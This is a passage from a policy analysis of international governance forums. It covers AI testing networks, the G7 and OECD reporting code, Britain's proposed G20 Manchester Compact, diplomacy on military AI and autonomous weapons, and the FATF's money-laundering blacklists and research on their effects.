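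Dropping "safety" from the network's name pleased Washington and also put the focus on measuring what AI models can do. Governments can agree on how to do this even when they disagree about how dangerous AI is, and that has kept the United States, the largest AI power, in the network. However, the network leaves each government or the companies to decide how much risk is too much.

The British institute now has more money than the American one. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million.

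The network has no formal tie to the UN. It is more likely to affect the UN's authority than its work, since the UN has never tested AI models. If governments at the Global Dialogue ever want common methods for testing AI models, the network's may be the only ones that governments have tried out together, and most of those at the Dialogue will have had no part in writing them.

### The G7 code and the OECD's questionnaire

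The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in May 2023. That October it published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's 11 points include testing models before and after release, watching for misuse, publishing what systems can and can't do, sharing information about incidents, protecting models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

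At first nobody checked whether companies did any of this. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, which is essentially a long questionnaire in seven parts:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and securing information;
- being open about advanced AI systems;
- internal governance and handling incidents;
- marking AI-generated content and tracing its origin;
- research on safety;
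- serving wider human and global interests.

A company answers in its own words, and the OECD publishes the answers online. It doesn't audit them.

Twenty organisations had reported by the time the OECD published its first analysis in September 2025. That is a modest number for an industry of this size, but it included some of the most important developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several large Japanese firms, including Fujitsu and NEC, and a preparatory school also reported, but Meta and xAI did not.

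The OECD found that the organisations used a range of methods to look for risks, often combining automated tests with "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Large technology companies paid more attention than the others to risks for society as a whole. Tools for marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks, were still at an early stage and rare outside the largest firms. These findings are much better evidence of what companies say they do than of their actual practices.

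Companies face no penalty for not reporting. The G7 can't fine them, and the OECD has no list of companies that ought to take part, so there is no official record of which ones haven't. A company that does report gets some good publicity, and the questionnaire may help it organise its own work. However, a vague report gets the same place on the OECD's website as a careful one. Stricter schemes tend to attract members when outsiders value their approval more, but the OECD doesn't give approval, so customers and investors seem to have little reason to value a company's participation.

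Law may matter more than voluntary schemes. Most risk management remains voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, but a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices compulsory. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a Californian law has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026. A company bound by these laws has less reason to spend time on the G7 questionnaire, unless regulators accept the same answers.

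The UN runs no reporting scheme for AI companies, so the G7 scheme does not replace a UN one here either. The UN Panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, few of which had been tested for their effect in practice, and it plans a thematic brief on the subject. The Hiroshima reports would be useful evidence for that brief, which could in turn provide the outside assessment the reports lack.

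### An earlier panel that never became one

The OECD's role dates from 2019, when its members adopted AI principles that the G20 then drew on for its own. The OECD also absorbed an earlier attempt at a scientific panel. In December 2018 France and Canada announced an International Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The United States resisted, fearing heavy regulation. The idea became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser set of expert groups that began work in June 2020 with the United States as a member.

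The Partnership produced studies and pilot projects, but never an assessment that governments treated as authoritative. In 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work to form a joint body of 44 countries. By then the Bletchley summit had commissioned its own report and the UN was designing its Panel. An outside body can therefore be formally responsible for a task without preventing the UN from doing it. The Partnership had worked on the subject for four years, and others still took it up, probably because it had gained so little authority.

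### Small groups and the countries they leave out

The most common complaint about these arrangements is that their membership is too exclusive. The UN Advisory Body counted 118 countries left out of seven initiatives, several of which came from the summits and the G7. Kenya is the only African member of the testing network, and China is not a member. WAICO, by contrast, is formally open to every state.

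The summits and the G7 have both tried to involve more governments. The number of signatories to the summit texts grew from 28 to nearly 90, and in 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for the Hiroshima process, initially with 49 countries and regions. But joining the Friends Group means supporting a code that the G7 governments and the EU had already written, and the commitments in the summit texts became weaker as more governments signed.

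Defenders of small groups reply that these groups do technical work faster, and the dates seem to support this. The Bletchley governments had an interim scientific report six months after their summit, while the UN took 22 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the Panel's first report. The testing network presented results on the day it launched.

Most of the UN's delay was political, though. Governments took 11 months to agree on the Panel's terms and almost six more to appoint its members. The members first met in March 2026 and finished their report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online. A small group's speed advantage in assessing risks is therefore mostly a one-off, because the UN won't have to set up its Panel again unless the Assembly lets it lapse.

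The case for a small membership is stronger for testing. An institute needs specialists, secure computers and companies willing to hand over unreleased models, and few governments have all of these. Adding 150 members without laboratories wouldn't improve the tests, and it would make companies more nervous about leaks. It would be fairer to keep the network small but ask its institutes to publish their methods, test models in more languages and share results with governments that can't test for themselves.

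### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain also bases its newest proposal partly on the speed of small groups. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that AI would be at the heart of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, with the aim of "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. Burnham said that after the 2008 financial crisis the G20 had formed small working groups to agree on principles for each country to carry out, and that this had "worked", according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

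On 30 November Burnham gave the plan more substance and a name. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI benefits the public, for instance in medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

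Leaders are to agree on the Compact at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The AI Security Institute will first publish draft technical standards, ahead of the G20 meeting in Miami. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, describes consensus on those standards as Britain's first task. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains that Britain is putting international agreement before its own AI law. Britain is therefore asking other governments to accept principles that it hasn't yet put into law itself.

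Burnham announced the G20 plan at the UN General Assembly, but the Downing Street statement doesn't mention the UN. It leaves out even the usual sentence about complementing the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. This may be an oversight. The summits and WAICO have said how they see their relation to the UN, but nobody has done so for the G20 plan.

The guardrails on incidents and independent checks cover tasks that the Assembly never gave to its AI bodies, so the Compact could fill a gap. The search for a single set of principles, however, could overlap with the Global Dialogue in New York, where governments are due to seek common understandings six months before the Manchester summit. Governments that expect to strike the main bargain in Manchester have a reason to say little in New York.

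Burnham also has to win over Washington, since the G20 decides by consensus. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press. The G20 has taken a different approach under American leadership, and its AI agreement that month mainly concerned productivity and industry (G20 Research Group, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, 2026). There is some support elsewhere. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI at the G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025, Deccan Herald reports, but Trump boycotted that meeting.

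The G20 has one advantage over the other clubs in that both the United States and China belong to it, along with India, Brazil and Russia. Besides its 19 member countries, it includes the European Union and the African Union, which represent another 77 UN members. The remaining 97 UN members, about half the total, have no seat, either directly or through one of the unions.

Burnham's favourite precedent shows how a UN process can be sidelined without being abolished. In 2009, while the G20 was reorganising financial regulation, the General Assembly held its own conference on the crisis. A commission led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz had prepared proposals for it, including a new economic council at the UN. Few leaders of large economies attended the conference, and governments never created the council. The countries that mattered most to the conference's success had already made their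 decisions in London. Britain could lower the risk of a repeat by presenting the draft AI standards at the Dialogue in May, while the G20 can still change them.

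## Military AI: the REAIM summits and the UN disarmament forums

The General Assembly kept military AI out of the mandates of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and WAICO's founding agreement covers only civilian uses. Governments discuss military AI in older UN disarmament forums and, since 2023, at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The founders of those summits later took the subject to the General Assembly, so it is the best of the three AI cases for testing whether an outside forum can contribute to the UN's work or only compete with it.

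### Consensus in Geneva, majorities in New York

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human approval. The operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone whose pilot decides when to fire isn't autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

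The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, so the parties could add one to regulate autonomous weapons. They first discussed the subject in 2014 and created a group of governmental experts on it in 2016.

The convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. In November 2023 the parties told the expert group to work out elements of a possible instrument, without settling whether it would be binding. The group would meet for ten days a year, adopt its report by consensus and submit it to a review conference in 2026. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, dismissed the mandate as more gathering of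 ideas.

All 193 UN members belong to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and decides by majority vote. The full Assembly then votes on the committee's drafts. Its resolutions don't bind states, but no single state can block them.

In 2023 the committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russia voted against it and complained that the text sought to undermine the expert group in Geneva. Russia was in effect objecting to regime shifting from one UN forum to another. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) defends the move because every state can take part in the Assembly, which can also consider ethics, human rights and the danger of an arms race. A second resolution, in 2024, created consultations in New York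 but no treaty negotiations, because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed negotiating a treaty.

### Two more years of talks

Support for negotiating grew in Geneva too. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript of a preparatory meeting (UN, 2026).

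Diplomats seem to have weakened the text to reach consensus. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text in the last 15 hours. They reportedly deleted a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner.

The review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on binding rules. In a First Committee vote in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

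In Geneva, five objectors were more than enough to block stronger language. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Activists accused powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking a stronger text.

The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu therefore said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the group must now develop an instrument, not just its elements. But the states that opposed negotiations can still block the result in 2028.

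### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. Companies, researchers and campaigners attend alongside governments. Each summit has ended with a voluntary text that governments can endorse.

| Summit | Text | Main content | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | National strategies and principles for military AI; further international discussion | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
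| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 20 actions on peace and security, responsible use and future governance | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Practical steps for armed forces, such as testing, training and record-keeping | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China rejected the Seoul text mainly because of its language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. Yet two months later President Xi affirmed with President Biden that humans should control such decisions. Beijing may have objected to the wording, or to accepting the principle in a forum that American allies had founded, more than to the principle itself.

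The A Coruña text is the most practical of the three. REAIM (2026) recommends that governments assess risks before they deploy an AI system, review new weapons for legality, keep audit trails and appoint an official responsible for military AI. Software that advises commanders should "support, not replace" human judgement. The text also recommends that governments consider crisis-communication arrangements and visits to each other's facilities, where national security allows.

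Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The count rose to 40 three weeks later and then to 45, according to the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, suggests that the summit lost momentum when the hosts postponed it from 2025, and also points to worsening US relations with China and Europe.

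Governments left out three of the five core recommendations from REAIM's expert commission: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear decisions, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. China did not return even though the nuclear recommendation was left out. As of February 2026, nobody had announced a host for a fourth summit.

### The American Political Declaration

At the Hague summit, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it published a revised version in November 2023. Endorsing states made non-binding commitments to review the legality of AI weapons, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

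Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. Endorsing states first met in Maryland that March and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. Austria, perhaps the most persistent advocate of a treaty on autonomous weapons, led the oversight group.

It is unclear how much of this survives under the Trump administration, which declined to endorse the A Coruña document and has opposed the UN resolutions on military AI since 2025. The declaration has no secretariat to keep its working groups going without Washington, so it could lapse without any government formally withdrawing.

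### How the subject reached the General Assembly

Governments had discussed military AI in several groups outside the UN before the General Assembly first took it up in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Netherlands and South Korea brought the subject to the Assembly by submitting a draft resolution to its First Committee weeks after the Seoul summit. The Dutch government's *Verenigde Naties (VN) nemen Nederlandse AI-resolutie aan* (2024) ("United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution") calls the resolution a result of the 2023 Call to Action.

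The UN General Assembly adopted the draft on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, focusing on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and recognised a need for "complementarity" with the expert group in Geneva. The two sponsors had thus written a division of labour into the resolution. WAICO's founders did not do this in their clause on convergence with the UN.

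The Secretary-General published the views in a June 2025 report, along with a catalogue of proposed rules and principles. That autumn the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a second resolution (80/58), with more than 60 co-sponsors. South Korea described it to the First Committee as part of a "step-by-step process". Under the resolution, states would meet in Geneva for three days to discuss the report and possible next steps, and the disarmament office would send the First Committee a factual summary.

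That meeting ran from 15 to 17 June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) calls it the first of its kind under UN auspices, though the disarmament office had already run smaller dialogues in 2025. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that on 30 October the First Committee approved a third resolution, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. In two years the sponsors moved from written submissions to a single meeting and then to plans for a dialogue.

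UN staff were involved with REAIM from the start. The UN's disarmament research institute advised the Dutch, South Korean and Spanish hosts and ran regional consultations for REAIM in 2025, according to UNIDIR (2026). None of this required a relationship agreement. The two sponsors reached the Assembly by submitting a draft resolution, which any UN member has the right to do.

### Votes and endorsements

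The UN resolutions on military AI have attracted far more states than the summits. The counts below are from the First Committee, and the full Assembly's totals sometimes differ by a few votes. They come from the UN, Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, and campaigners' tallies, including Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Counts with three figures list votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

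| Year | States endorsing the REAIM text | Resolution on military AI | Resolution on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More than 50 | None | 164–5–8 |
| 2024 | More than 60 | 165–2–6 | 161–3–13 |
| 2025 | No summit | 163–5–5 | 156–5–8 |
| 2026 | 45 | 171 in favour | 163 in favour, 5 against |

In 2026 almost nine in ten UN members voted for the military AI resolution, while fewer than one in four endorsed the A Coruña text. The summit's supporters were also much less geographically diverse. Of the 45 countries on the Spanish list, 28 were European, not counting Türkiye, Armenia and Georgia, and only four were African.

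But the two numbers are not directly comparable, because endorsing the A Coruña text is more demanding than voting for the resolution, even though neither text is binding. Governments that vote for the resolution agree that the Assembly should collect views and hold talks, while those that endorse the A Coruña text accept recommendations on how their own armed forces should buy, test and use AI.

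Support at the UN falls quickly when a resolution is more demanding, as another vote shows. In 2025 Mexico proposed that humans keep control over nuclear command systems, a subject close to the one governments left out at A Coruña. The Assembly adopted Mexico's text by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to a UN account of the session. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained.

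China and the United States moved in different directions. China did not oppose or abstain on the first military AI resolution in committee, although it had rejected the Seoul text two months earlier. The United States voted for that resolution but against its successor in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the text risked "the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. Moving the subject into the UN brought in many more states but did not keep American support.

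Some observers think the UN track explains why support for REAIM fell. RSIS calls this misleading, because REAIM's own founders sponsored the UN resolutions to bring its ideas to more states. But whoever proposed the Geneva meeting, a government that can discuss military AI with everyone there has less reason to send a minister to a REAIM summit. If either forum is losing participants to the other, REAIM is losing them to the UN.

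### Did the summits draw effort away from a treaty?

Critics say REAIM and the Political Declaration gave governments an easier alternative to a treaty on autonomous weapons. A government could endorse some principles, appear responsible and remain free to build the weapons. Voluntary texts also take up diplomats' time, and the phrase "responsible use" may imply that armies will inevitably use these systems.

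The United States provides the best evidence for this charge. In 2023 and 2024 it endorsed both REAIM texts and promoted its own declaration while opposing treaty negotiations, which looks like forum shopping.

REAIM's defenders can reply that the summits cover uses of AI that the treaty talks leave out. For example, a program might sort phone records and drone footage to suggest people to bomb, with an officer approving each strike. Since a human makes the final decision, the program is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, however poor its suggestions. Campaigners for a treaty also recognise these wider dangers. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza.

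This reply is good but incomplete. The subjects overlap, because the summits' principles apply to all military AI, including autonomous weapons. The distinction is also small in practice, because an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds may add little to the machine's selection.

The timing doesn't fit well with the charge that the summits diverted effort from the UN. States had discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for nearly nine years before the first REAIM summit without agreeing to negotiate. Since then they have agreed on elements of an instrument and begun to develop one. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe the autonomous weapons talks as expanding from Geneva to New York in 2025, while the UN's work on other military AI was also growing. The summits may not have caused any of this progress, since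 the war in Ukraine and rapid advances in AI gave governments enough reason to act. But if the summits diverted effort, they didn't divert enough to stop the treaty talks from speeding up.

Participation is more informative, because if the charge were right, opponents of a treaty would gather at the summits. None of the five states that voted against the autonomous weapons resolution in October 2026 had endorsed the A Coruña text. Four of the seven that proposed treaty negotiations in November had endorsed it: Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama. Six of the 21 states listed as sponsors in the UN General Assembly's draft resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) endorsed the text, or 29 per cent, compared with 23 per cent of all UN members. The numbers are small, but they give no sign that supporting one process discouraged governments from supporting the other. The Netherlands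 co-founded REAIM, and a Dutch ambassador chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026.

After 2025, the United States dropped REAIM and went on opposing a treaty, so its objection evidently didn't depend on having a softer forum available. If voluntary texts had been its substitute for a treaty, losing interest in them should have made a treaty somewhat more attractive, or at least left it needing another alternative. Similarly, Russia blocked stronger language in Geneva without ever having endorsed a REAIM text.

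The REAIM summits may still have taken some staff time away from UN work, and small delegations have little to spare. Endorsement lists wouldn't show this because they don't record how many hours a foreign ministry spent on each process. The problem may get worse now that military AI has moved into the UN, because the expert group's work on an instrument and the new structured dialogue could require the same people over the next two years.

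## Money laundering: the Financial Action Task Force and the Security Council

The founders of REAIM got a General Assembly resolution on military AI within two years of their first summit. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that writes standards against money laundering. It had existed for 16 years when the Security Council urged states to follow its advice, which many governments were already trying to do.

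Money laundering means disguising the profits of crime as legitimate income. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* gives estimates of $1.6 trillion to $4 trillion a year. The Financial Action Task Force has no founding treaty and can't oblige any government to act. Yet nearly every country now has laws modelled on its recommendations, which makes it the most useful precedent for anyone who hopes a non-binding body can change what states do.

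### From a one-year mandate to 200 jurisdictions

G7 leaders created the Task Force at their Paris summit in July 1989, mainly out of concern about the drug trade. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) lists the founders as the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other rich countries, including the banking centres Switzerland and Luxembourg. The founders gave it a one-year mandate, which governments kept renewing until 2019, when they made it open-ended. The Task Force published 40 Recommendations in April 1990. Governments added terrorist financing to its work in 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction later. It now has about 40 members and a small secretariat, which Zerden (2022) puts at 65 people.

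Under the Recommendations, governments should make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, have the power to freeze criminal assets, and help each other's investigators. Banks should verify who their customers are, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, check risky clients more closely, and report suspicious payments to a national financial intelligence unit.

Most countries are not members of the Task Force but belong to one of nine regional bodies, such as the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, whose members promise to apply its Recommendations and to review each other. Together, the Task Force and these bodies cover more than 200 jurisdictions, according to the FATF (2026). This is more than the number of UN members because territories such as the Cayman Islands count separately.

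### Reviews and lists

The Task Force checks compliance through peer review, which it calls mutual evaluation. Experts from other governments and organisations study a country's laws, visit it, and draft a report that the country can dispute before all the members discuss it. The report rates the country's laws against each of the 40 Recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". It also gives 11 ratings for results, from "high" to "low". A country whose law requires banks to check their customers can therefore do well on laws but badly on results if its regulator never punishes a bank for ignoring the requirement.

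The Task Force can publicly list a country that gets bad ratings. In the last round of reviews, 20 failing marks on the Recommendations were enough to start the process. The country then usually had a year to improve before the Task Force decided whether to list it.

The Task Force's grey and black lists are both only advice to governments. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to a plan for fixing their problems. According to its *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), the Task Force added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to this list in June 2026 and removed Algeria and Namibia. The black list is for countries that don't cooperate. The Task Force asks governments to make their banks apply stricter checks to these countries and, in the worst cases, to restrict business with them.

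### What the Security Council urges and what it requires

The Task Force's work is tied to the UN in both directions. In Recommendation 36, it tells countries to join and carry out four UN treaties: the conventions on drug trafficking (1988), terrorist financing (1999), organised crime (2000) and corruption (2003). In February 2020 it put Iran back on its black list for failing to enact laws implementing the conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing. Responsible Statecraft's *Trump administration pressures global financial watchdog to 'blacklist' Iran* (2020) reports that the Task Force called on its members to apply "effective countermeasures". American pressure played a part, but a body outside the UN still used its strongest sanction to support UN treaties that have no comparable sanction of their own.

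The Security Council has endorsed the FATF Recommendations, most importantly in resolutions 1617 (2005) and 2462 (2019). The legal force of these resolutions depends on the verbs they use.

| Text | Operative words | What follows | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force Recommendation 36 | Countries "should" | Join and carry out the UN conventions | None |
| Resolution 1373 (2001) | "Decides that all States shall" | Make terrorist financing a crime | Binding |
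| Resolution 1617 (2005) | "Strongly urges" | Implement the Task Force's Recommendations | None |
| Resolution 2462 (2019), paragraph 4 | "Strongly urges" | Implement the revised Recommendations | None |
| Resolution 2462 (2019), paragraph 5 | "Decides that all States shall" | Have serious criminal offences for terrorist financing | Binding |

Article 25 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but when the Council "urges", it is recommending. The Council adopted resolution 2462 unanimously under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to peace (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Calling upon Member States to Combat, Criminalize*, 2019). The Charity & Security Network, an American group that works on the effects of these rules on charities, calls the resolution binding on all member states. Even under Chapter VII,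 that is true only of the paragraphs in which the Council decided something. The Task Force was more careful in its own statement, writing that the resolution "urges" countries to implement the Recommendations and "requires" them to criminalise terrorist financing (FATF, 2019).

The UN has kept its treaties and the power to bind states, and several UN bodies attend the Task Force's meetings as observers. But the UN has given up some authority, and the Task Force has replaced it to a limited extent, with the Security Council's consent. The Task Force's roughly 40 members write the detailed rules, revise them at will and decide who is breaking them, and the Council has asked all 193 UN members to follow the rules. This has probably helped the UN treaties. Only four states had joined the terrorist financing convention before the attacks of September 2001, and about 190 belong to it now. The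 Task Force was not the only cause, because resolution 1373 also called on states to join.

### Which came first, the duty or the laws?

The slow response to resolution 1373 suggests that legal duty was not what moved governments to pass strong laws on terrorist financing. The Security Council required countries to make terrorist financing a crime, but many passed laws with large gaps. Julia Morse, the political scientist who described competitive regime creation with Robert Keohane, said in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that about 20 countries had strong laws in 2009, eight years after the resolution. The Task Force issued the first of its current lists in February 2010, and some six years later more than 100 countries had strong laws.

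Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that the lists caused much of this change. In a later book, she compares how long listed and unlisted countries took to adopt a strong law. After five years, nearly all the listed countries had one, compared with about a quarter of the others. Overall, listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. None of them had a strong law in 2009, while about a fifth of the countries that the Task Force never listed did. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, were slower than many poorer countries on the list.

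The comparison has some weaknesses. The Task Force doesn't list countries at random, and a listed country also gets a detailed plan, foreign advice and the attention of its own ministers, any of which might help it pass a law sooner. Morse also judges a law's strength by the Task Force's standard, so a government might have satisfied the Council in 2002 and still failed her test. Even so, the difference between the two groups is large and began when the lists did, so it is hard to explain without the lists.

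### How a list reaches a parliament

Morse calls the mechanism "market enforcement". Banks have to judge which customers are risky, and the country a payment comes from is an easy clue. When the Task Force lists a country, foreign banks may ask customers there more questions, delay their payments, charge them more or close their accounts. Local banks and businesses then press their government to do what is needed to get off the list.

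The Philippines is one of her examples. Foreign lending to its banks held up when the country was first put on the grey list in 2010, but fell steeply as the listing went on and the Task Force threatened to move the country to a worse category. Sending money home also became more expensive for Filipinos working abroad. The companies that handle those payments lobbied for reform, and the Philippines passed a law against terrorist financing in June 2012.

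Foreign banks care mainly because their home governments have turned the Recommendations into binding rules and fine banks that break them. Standard Chartered, for example, had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. Regulators also react directly to listings. The Task Force published its first blacklist in June 2000, and a month later the US Treasury's financial crime unit issued warnings about Liechtenstein, the Cayman Islands and others. The unit withdrew the warnings only after those jurisdictions began to comply, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Law and Economics of Blacklisting* (2022).

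"Market pressure" is a slightly misleading name, because the pressure comes from the legal duty of banks in places like New York and London to check their customers. The listed country itself has no legal duty to follow the Recommendations. This resembles the case in the earlier worked example where outsiders honour only the stricter scheme, except that here governments have given the outsiders a legal reason to do so.

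### Does money really leave?

Whether listing does much financial damage is disputed. In a 2019 article, Morse used quarterly data on cross-border bank lending from 2010 to 2015 and found that listing reduced this lending by about 15 per cent. Her main analysis covered 39 countries, only ten of them listed, because many countries lacked data on the other variables in her model.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, looked at all kinds of capital. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 mostly emerging and developing economies, of which 81 had enough data for the main estimate and 28 of those had been on the list. The difficulty is that a badly run country might lose investors and get listed for the same reasons. There were 2,842 possible control variables, such as credit ratings, American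 interest rates and combinations of them, and the researchers let an algorithm choose among them in three steps:

1. It picked the variables that best predicted capital inflows.
2. It picked the variables that best predicted listing.
3. An ordinary regression then estimated the effect of listing while controlling for everything picked in either step.

Inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 10.5), so a country with an annual output of $100 billion would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows in a quarter. This estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement. With one quarter on either side, the estimate falls to 4.8 per cent, and Kida and Paetzold accept that the wider window may reflect other problems. Listings made up only 0.7 per cent of their observations.

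Two American political scientists, Case-Ruchala and Nance, dispute that this effect exists. They presented their first results in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (2021) and published an expanded version in 2024. Rerunning Morse's analysis without the control variables allowed them to include all 47 listed countries and 88 others. The estimated fall in bank lending shrank to less than 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They then used a newer method designed for countries that join a list at different times, and found no significant effect on bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

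Their first result, which uses a larger sample, casts serious doubt on Morse's estimate of a 15 per cent fall. But the newer method's confidence interval for quarterly bank lending runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, so it can't rule out Morse's figure, a much larger fall or a rise.

Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, tried to separate the effect of a listing from the effect of investors anticipating it during the review. They estimate that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP around a listing, between a sixth and a third of the IMF paper's figure. Looking only at the days of publication, they find a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list. The losses are concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in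 countries open to trade and foreign capital.

Being listed seems most likely to cause a moderate loss for open, developing economies, and the IMF's 7.6 per cent looks too high. But governments may react even when they stand to lose little money. Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed specialists who screen customers for banks, and learned that banks consult dozens of lists and buy detailed data on individual clients, so the Task Force's lists have little effect on their decisions. Yet officials in listed countries act as if the lists were ruinous, and governments change their laws because they expect a punishment that mostly doesn't come. Case-Ruchala and Nance call this a "rational myth". If they are right, the Task Force's influence could fade once finance ministries read the evidence.

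### Where the pressure is weak

An FATF listing works best on countries that need foreign banks but whose business those banks can afford to lose. Morse found that countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest. North Korea and Iran have stayed on the black list for years, partly because sanctions had already cut them off from most international banking, so they had less to lose.

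The Task Force has less leverage over large powers, because banks can't avoid them. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for identifying the real owners of companies, but the Task Force never listed it. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but by June 2026 it hadn't put Russia on either of its lists, although Ukraine had asked it to.

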